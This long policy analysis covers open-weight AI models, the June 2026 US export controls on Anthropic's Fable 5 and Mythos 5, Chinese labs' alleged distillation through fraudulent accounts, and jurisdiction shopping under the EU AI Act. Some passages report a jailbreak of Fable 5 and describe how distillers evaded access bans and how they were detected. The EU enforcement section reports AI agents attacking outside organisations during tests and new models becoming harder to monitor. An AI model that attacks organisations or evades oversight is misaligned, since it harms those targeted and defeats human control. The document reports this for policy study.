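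The lag could change for reasons that have little to do with technical skill. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba and keep their best models closed, open models will fall further behind even if Chinese research continues at the same pace. Withholding a closed model can also lengthen the lag, because rivals need access to a model to distil it. Anthropic says outsiders can extract 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning because of its new defences. But a single company could end the lag immediately by publishing a leading model.

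The value of a four-to-seven-month delay depends on the danger. It can be quite valuable against hacking, because defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. Organisations that are slow to install repairs would gain less. A few months is little time to prepare for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. In either case, the delay helps only if the developer tells defenders what its model can do.

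### What open release offers, and the replies

A lower price is the most concrete benefit. American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones when customers pay by usage. Uren notes that the House report doesn't estimate the cost of running an open model privately, which may be higher than the usage price for a company that can't keep its chips busy. Companies also like being able to change a model. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". A business that runs its own copy can keep customers' data on its own machines, and its supplier can't withdraw that copy or raise its price.

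None of these advantages requires publishing the most dangerous models. A customer-service system doesn't need to be able to write cyberattacks. A developer could publish a model some months after the closed version, or without certain abilities, and still give most businesses what they want. This is probably the strongest reply to the economic case, but it assumes that someone can tell in advance which abilities are dangerous and can remove them without damaging the rest of the model.

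Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model's inner workings without its developer's permission. Developers of closed models can give selected researchers access, as they already do for safety tests, but then they choose who can criticise them. Supporters add that publishing weights stops a few companies from controlling an important technology, though large-scale use still depends on access to chips.

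The security argument is the most disputed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says open models strengthen security, and Hugging Face says they can outperform commercial models at cyber defence. A hospital with sensitive records may be able to use a model for this only if it runs on the hospital's own machines. But attackers can use the same model, and they need to find only one weakness, while the hospital has to repair all of them. The balance may depend on timing, because a model no better than what criminals already have gives defenders a tool at little extra risk, while the first model with a new ability gives attackers a chance to use it before anyone has prepared.

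Critics of Chinese models also warn that the developer may have hidden harmful behaviour in the weights. Uren finds the House report "a bit handwavy" on this point, because any model could have problems that ordinary tests can't detect. His criticism is fair on the evidence. A buyer might still reasonably trust some developers less than others, but isolating the model and checking its actions, as DoorDash says it does, would help protect the buyer regardless of who made the model.

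### Whether a national ban is useless

Opponents of national restrictions say that a ban achieves nothing when developers elsewhere keep publishing. For a safety rule, this is nearly right. If the United States banned Kimi, hackers in Ohio and Minsk could still download it, and the ban would mainly take the model away from people who obey the law, including some defenders.

Mass commercial use is easier to control, because businesses need cloud companies, contracts and insurance, which are all easy to regulate. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most companies do, so Chinese models' share of the whole American market could be much lower. On the other hand, its figures leave out private copies. Either way,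 much of this business runs through companies that would obey an American law.

The threat of restrictions already seems to have some effect. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", although no law required it to. Cursor had another reason to switch, since its owner, SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models. Airbnb emphasised that it used only a limited number of Chinese models.

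A commercial ban could therefore reduce American dependence on Chinese developers and keep their models out of banks and power stations. It might cost those developers less than its supporters hope, because a company that runs a free copy on its own servers may pay Moonshot nothing. American businesses would bear much of the cost, unless they could switch to American open models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron or Reflection AI's Beam.

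The House committees want a national programme to build better American open models, and a bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote their use. These measures could be an effective way to compete with China, but they would also put more capable weights into circulation. The United States could not recall those weights, just as China cannot recall Kimi.

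## Restricting models that stay on the developer's servers

The developer of a closed model can switch it off for everyone, which nobody can do once the weights are public. The US government relied on this in June 2026, when it applied export controls to the use of an AI model for the first time.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a German engineer in Anthropic's offices as well as a bank in Frankfurt.

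Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It did so within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption applied only to Mythos 5. Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

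The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found one in Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little when Fable became unavailable. Outsiders can't easily judge which account is correct, because the government had given the company only verbal evidence by 12 June.

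The order got two AI models withdrawn in an evening. One American company held every authorised copy of the weights, and anyone with an account could check whether it had complied. The withdrawal could not take back answers that users had already received. Enforcement was much slower in the case of Megaspeed, which the government did not put on the Entity List until 17 months after Nvidia stopped supplying it.

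### Sorting users by nationality

A developer can block whole countries by internet address, at least for users who don't disguise their location. But it can't tell a user's citizenship from an internet address in California. Many people also use a model through their employer's account or another company's product that passes their questions on. In those cases the developer may never learn who they are.

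Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The Commerce Department estimated that checking a foreign cloud customer would cost $39, and at that rate 100 million checks would cost $3.9 billion. Automated checks on consumers would be much cheaper, but they would still need the right documents. An ordinary American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship, and roughly half of Americans have no passport.

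The order's wording also fitted the danger badly, because keeping out only foreigners would still have let American criminals use the same jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, which made the order a more complete safety measure but also far more disruptive for everyone else.

A ban on access by foreign nationals could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein points out. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban shuts most engineers at American AI companies out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

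The exemption of 26 June listed organisations and covered their foreign staff, so Anthropic no longer had to ask who at a listed company was American. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, the listed partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. A list of a hundred names is practical, but it leaves out most lawful users.

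### Is an answer an export?

The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Department some factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person.

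The harder question is what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| What the government might control | Argument for control | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | They never leave Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users don't receive them |
| Particular answers | An answer could contain information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon | The order covered the whole models, including harmless answers |
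| Any use of the model | Users abroad gain its abilities | The Bureau has traditionally treated remote use of software as outside export law |

The Bureau stated that traditional view in advice published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule distinguished potential access to technology from its "release", meaning a disclosure that reveals the technology. A user who receives an answer from a model doesn't see its weights or source code. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which also suggests that many lawmakers thought the Bureau lacked this power.

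The government's best reply is probably that access to a model may transfer the technology a little at a time, through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The distillation argument is also much stronger against a customer who collects millions of answers than against someone who asks ten questions, so it supports limiting how many answers a customer can collect more than it supports banning foreigners.

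Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If a court did accept that a model's answer is an export, a developer could be penalized even if a customer had deceived it with false papers, because civil penalties under US export law don't require intent.

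### Where users went

On 13 June the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that, Dawn reports, did nearly as well as leading American models on several benchmarks. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model the next day, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. A model like GLM-5.2 takes too long to train and test for the order to have prompted its development, though the order could have affected when Zhipu released it and how the company advertised it.

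The figures on use need the same caution. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, a little over four percentage points a month. At that rate, it would have fallen by about two and a half points in the 18 days of the controls even without the order. Use of Chinese open-weight models had also been growing there since late 2024, when they handled less than 2% of the traffic. By 2026 their share among the top models was about 61%, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

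Most of the shift therefore happened before the order, and lower prices can explain much of it. Weekly figures for Anthropic's models before, during and after the ban would be a much better test. American companies could also have lost share without losing customers, if their sales grew but the Chinese models grew faster.

Customers' comments suggest that the order strengthened their existing preference for using several suppliers. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that depending on one frontier model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable". Haitham Mengad, a co-founder of a music start-up, said that losing Fable made him see open models as an alternative.

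A company that lost access to Fable could probably find another model to write its customer emails, but a security team had no equal substitute among open models, which were well behind at hacking and defending against it even in July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open model stronger than its predecessors. On 41 tasks attacking a web browser's software, K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on about 20 tasks, although the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users would meet.

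### Buying access under another name

Anthropic had blocked Chinese companies long before the June order. It doesn't sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. A blocked company can go through a reseller in a permitted country or open accounts under false names, and use the answers to train its own model. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

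Anthropic later made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee. It alleged that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not appear to have published the letter, but Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* relies on a copy that Bloomberg saw. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* dates the exchanges from 22 April to 5 June.

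In September Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies, and raised its figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives enough detail to work out how busy the accounts were in several operations:

| Alleged operation | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
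|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | about 300,000 | about 6 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | more than 3,500 | almost 3 million | about 850 |

The average account in Alibaba's spring campaign asked 26 questions a day, as plenty of programmers do. Such an account would look normal by itself and be much harder to notice than one averaging 850 questions a day, so Anthropic had to find what connected it to the others. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, the company compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them.

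Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers without telling the customers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that one such question, linked to the Chinese army, was a request for an analysis of camera surveillance. If so, someone whom Anthropic would have refused got an answer from Claude without having to evade its restrictions or even knowing which model had written the answer.

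These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. Its letter asked Congress to penalise the Chinese companies and to close gaps in the chip controls. Alibaba declined to comment to Bloomberg and had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it went to press. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News about the February accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a former research dean at SenseTime, which Anthropic also later named, says that distillation is a common industry technique and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. He is right that distillation is common, but he doesn't address the false accounts.

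EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies made a similar accusation against six companies in an advisory of 8 September. It notes that the published figures don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is too little to replace the main training run, but it could be valuable for the refinement that follows, where Anthropic says Alibaba used it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains to the companies accused in February "substantial" but could not measure them.

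Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation on this scale. In June two senators planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies for such distillation. Until Congress passes a measure like this, developers have to rely mainly on their own defences.

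### The defences of October

A model's reasoning transcripts, which it writes before its final answer, are more useful for distillation than the answer alone. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes measures that mainly protect these transcripts. The company made it harder to move reasoning data between accounts and added a two-stage classifier that recognises attempts to extract the reasoning. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it limits persistent offenders' usage or charges them for blocked requests.

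Anthropic's early estimate is that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data. If the number of exchanges fell by the same proportion, Alibaba's 151 million would become 1.5 million to 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total that had alarmed Anthropic in February. The estimate leaves out any campaign that Anthropic has not discovered, and a rival can still learn from final answers.

Protecting one model can also lead attackers to target another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The defences partly succeeded, because Zhipu had to learn from a weaker model. To prevent such extraction, the developer would have to protect or withdraw its older models as well.

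The classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but among 100 million harmless requests that could still mean up to 100,000 mistakes. Safeguards can also affect people who are never flagged. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this hurts it with customers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relays the worry that a company able to trace false accounts to a laboratory can also identify ordinary users who expected privacy.

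Some of the limits were invisible to users. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's statement at Fable's launch that its safeguards against building competing models would make some answers less effective without notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden safeguard is harder for a rival to test, but a lawful researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the company intervened, so has no reason to appeal.

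### Would identity checks help?

Requiring every user to show a passport would stop the crudest false accounts, but it would do less against a company that can pay real people to open accounts for it. If each borrowed identity cost $50, the 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's alleged spring campaign would cost $1.25 million, which is trivial for a company of its size, and Zhipu's 273 would cost less than $14,000.

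Limits on use make the checks more effective. If each verified person could ask 100 questions a day, Alibaba's busiest day would have needed 30,000 people instead of about 3,500 accounts. The identities would still cost only $1.5 million, but organising that many people without a leak or a visible pattern would be difficult. However, honest customers who automate their work would constantly exceed such a limit, so the developer would have to examine them individually.

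Business customers are also hard to screen, because the developer can verify the company without knowing who uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. With such controls, a hospital would have to check its nurses' citizenship before they could use an office tool. A dishonest reseller could make up the records, as it could when renting out chips.

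It seems more sensible to base the checks on what a customer wants to do. Someone who wants help with a letter could use a model with little more than an email address, while an organisation that wants the strongest hacking abilities, or millions of answers a month, would have to prove who it is and accept monitoring. This would spare most lawful users and leave far fewer customers to check. But it depends on safeguards that keep the dangerous abilities away from everyone else, and Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about those safeguards in June.

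Foreign defenders would still need a way to qualify. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable and Mythos without warning or any contractual remedy. The exemption of 26 June restored access only to selected American organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate guarantees of access, and they recommend keeping open-weight models in reserve. In August, five Democratic senators were still asking the administration what standards it used to decide that a model was a security risk (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Without published standards, a hospital in Manchester that has passed every identity check still can't know what would cause it to lose access again.

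## Developers and users who change jurisdiction

The US government could switch off Fable for the whole world because Anthropic is an American company. In principle, a developer that dislikes its government's rules can leave, and a customer who loses a model can look for another abroad. "Jurisdiction shopping" covers four such moves, which differ widely in cost and in the laws they avoid.

| What moves | Main cost | What it can escape | What it usually can't escape |
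|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Staff, investors, government contracts | Duties on companies based in the old country | Laws of the countries where it still sells |
| The training run | Renting chips and moving data | Laws on acts that happen during training, such as copying text | Laws that apply when the model goes on sale |
| The product, out of a strict market | All revenue from that market | Most of that market's rules | Rules at home and in other markets |
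| The user's connection | A few dollars a month for a VPN | A local block | Laws on what the user does with the model |

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's traffic through a server in another country, so that the user appears to be there.

Moving the company is the hardest of the four. Barnett notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance the leading models, which could make it hard for a government to recruit them unnoticed into a secret programme. He also warns that researchers could undermine a future limit on AI research by moving to a country that refuses to cooperate with monitoring.

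Training a model abroad is much easier than moving a company, and it has already helped defeat a legal claim. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying its photographs to train an image generator. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. The High Court then rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, so Stability AI avoided liability on both claims while remaining in London.

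### How laws reach beyond borders

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Offering the model through an app or a programming interface counts as placing it on the market, so the Act covers a company in Hangzhou that sells access to customers in Lyon. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative within it, unless its model falls under the exemption for some open models. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not make the representative pay the provider's fines.

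The Act also requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. To stop providers from avoiding that law by training abroad, the preamble states that the requirement applies wherever the training took place. A preamble guides judges but creates no duties by itself, so a court may have to decide how far the requirement applies outside the EU.

American export rules apply to goods and technology even after they leave the country, which is how they cover the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. They can also apply to people wherever they work. The October 2022 rule restricted American citizens, residents and companies from helping advanced chip factories in China, and ASML, the Dutch lithography company, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

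California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing power it has used to train a model, not by where it has its headquarters. The state's power to enforce the law comes from what the developer does there, such as employing people or selling to Californians. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would therefore gain little by moving.

### Why customers are a stronger hold than chips

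A developer can train a model in any country with enough chips and electricity and move the resulting file elsewhere, but the EU's 450 million potential users remain in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the Greek newspaper Naftemporiki that many American technology companies have more users in the EU than at home and must follow its rules to operate there.

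How strong this hold is depends on how much the company earns in the market. Suppose a company gets a share *s* of its worldwide revenue from the EU and keeps a margin *m* on it. Complying costs a share *c* of worldwide revenue each year, and the company expects the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, with probability *p*. It gains by staying as long as:

*m* × *s* > *c* + 0.03 × *p*

If *s* is 20% and *m* is 50%, the EU contributes an amount equal to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. Even a company that expected the maximum fine every year would do better to stay, as long as compliance cost less than 7% of its worldwide revenue. If *s* is only 2%, the EU contributes 1%, and a one-in-three chance of the fine makes leaving worthwhile even if compliance is free. But leaving would not cancel a fine for past breaches.

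The formula doesn't work for a company with no European assets, because the Commission may be unable to collect the fine. Such a company can keep serving European users until somebody blocks it. Regulators also lose their leverage over developers that don't need customers, such as a military laboratory or a company that uses a model only for its own research, because these developers may never place the model on any market.

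### What developers have done

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters because of AI safety rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Critics of California's proposed AI laws predicted that developers would leave the state, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. Elon Musk moved SpaceX, which later bought his AI company xAI, from California to Texas, but he cited a California law about schools and gender identity.

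The closest case is Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. It built AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer. American limits on investment and chips, not safety rules, made China a difficult base for it. Moving did not free it from Chinese law. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese technology export rules.

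Developers withhold products from a jurisdiction much more often than they leave it. Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) grant no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based mainly there. Meta had blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. Its dispute with regulators at the time was mostly about training on Europeans' personal data. Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for some of its Hunyuan models.

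A licence deters businesses that worry about being sued, but it doesn't stop anyone in Paris from downloading a reposted copy. Meta's terms also let Europeans use products that others build on the excluded models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product sold there, the second company takes on the model provider's duties. A small software firm could therefore inherit obligations that Meta chose to avoid, and have much less information to help it meet them.

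More often, companies release a product in Europe some months late:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | about 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | about 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | about 5 months | Competition law |
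| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months | Not explained in detail |

The delays show that developers will hold a product back from a strict market but usually release it there eventually. They don't show how developers respond to the AI Act's safety duties, because all four products reached Europe before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

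### Blocking a foreign app

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, though people who had already installed it could still use it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

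South Korea had more success with DeepSeek. New downloads of its app stopped there in February 2025, though existing users kept their access. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative and changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April. The block worked because DeepSeek wanted new Korean users and because Apple and Google, which both do business in Korea, control the app stores. It did not affect DeepSeek's published weights, which other companies could still host.

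In March 2023, after an order from the same Italian authority, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for avoiding blocks rose at the same time, which suggests that many of them soon got around the block. It probably worked for longer on other users, since programmers are better than most people at avoiding blocks. OpenAI still had a reason to negotiate, and it restored the service after giving users more information and more control over their data.

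### EU enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can test models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how providers must give the Commission's testers access and how the Commission appoints outside experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

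The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm acts as a representative for foreign providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Under the Act, a model provider can be fined for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer.

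Virkkunen said the Commission had questioned roughly ten companies on security and roughly twenty on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that the copyright group alone included more than thirty companies, none of which had published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

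Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the recipients include OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Chinese companies' names and replies are not public. This is the closest the Commission has come to acting against a provider without European assets, although some of the Chinese companies may have offices or property in Europe.

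OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to reach, since both have offices in Dublin. In July, both companies told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside organisations before the attacks became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reports that the companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but these did not satisfy the AI Office, which then sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had further asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

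These cases may test the limits of a law based on market access. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the attacks happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the testing. The Commission could answer that a provider's duty to manage the risks of a model already on sale includes testing it safely, but this is much harder to argue for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If the lawyers are right, a developer could escape the Act during the most dangerous stage of its work without moving any of that work to another jurisdiction.

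By early December there was no public report of a fine, compulsory evaluation or market restriction under these rules. Four months is a short time for such a case, and the Commission has few people to bring one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, fewer than four for each of the ten companies that received security questions. Uuk describes a November open letter that called on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' declarations about their computing and test results, and then to use evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

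Experience with European data protection law suggests that such fines would be hard to collect. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, has no office in the EU. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities fined it a total of about €96 million, and no payment has become public. The Dutch authority then considered whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

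The Commission doesn't have to collect money from the provider to remove a model from the market. It only needs app stores, cloud companies and business customers in Europe to cooperate. But removal would hurt Europeans who depend on the model. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. The Commission may therefore hesitate to order a leading model off the market when few European alternatives exist.

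### Does competition between states lower standards?

On one view, states that compete for AI companies will keep weakening their rules, because a strict state risks losing investment to a lenient one. When it relaxes its rules, its neighbours follow. States also have a military motive to relax rules on AI. Barnett points out that a country that slows its AI development alone may fall behind its rivals.

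Several standards have become weaker. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, soon after Vice-President Vance had urged Europe not to strangle technology companies. Virkkunen denied yielding to American pressure and told the Greek newspaper Ta Nea that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act. California and New York also cut back their AI laws after industry objected.

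All this happened without any frontier developer relocating. That is weak evidence against the argument, because a threat to leave can work without being carried out. But the EU has faced at least as much pressure from the US government as from companies looking to relocate. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and promised that it would pay "a very big price".

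Not all standards have fallen. The duties for the most advanced models took effect on time. The amendments that delayed other rules also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

### Does a large market export its rules?

The opposing argument is that companies adopt a large market's rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. EU officials describe it differently. Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU technology policy, denied trying to "de facto legislate for the entire world" (Axios, *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer*, 2024). Virkkunen said in August 2026 that international companies take EU rules into account and that Europe thereby helps set standards (Cakirtekin, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing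 human control*, 2026).

Whether European rules change what a company does elsewhere depends on whether it can split its product by country. A developer can easily launch later in Europe, turn off a feature there or write a different licence, so Americans gain little from European rules on such matters. It can't easily secure its weights for Europe alone, since a thief who steals them in Oregon has the same model that Europeans use. Safety tests are similar, because a developer that tests a model's hacking abilities learns about the model it sells everywhere. The EU is therefore more likely to export its security and testing duties than its rules on personal data.

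Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act. Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. This fits the argument fairly well, but leading developers were already doing much of what the code covers, and California law requires some of it. Timing is better evidence that legal power matters. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026, before enforcement began, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information.

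Online gambling is a useful comparison because regulators have measured how much of it stays within the law. The Netherlands began licensing gambling sites in 2021. In 2025 its regulator estimated that more than nine in ten players used only licensed sites, but that these sites received only about half of the money players lost. If a tenth of the players accounted for the other half, they lost on average nine times as much as the other players. Access to the Dutch market was enough to bring most players under Dutch rules, but not the heaviest gamblers, whom the rules were largely meant to protect.

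A host state can also protect companies from other countries' laws, as Malta has done for online gambling. Courts in Austria and Germany ordered gambling sites based in Malta to refund players' losses. In 2023 Malta, which earns a good deal from the industry, passed a law barring its courts from enforcing such judgments against companies it had licensed. No state is known to have done this for an AI developer, but a small country that wanted to attract one could pass a similar law.

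The EU has more leverage over OpenAI than the Netherlands has over a casino in Curaçao. Only a handful of companies can train a leading AI model, and most of them want European customers, whereas a gambling site is cheap to set up. Once a model's weights are public, though, small companies anywhere can offer it with little investment, and the market becomes more like online gambling. Most Europeans would probably keep using the well-known services, but someone planning a cyberattack would have good reason to choose a provider outside European jurisdiction.
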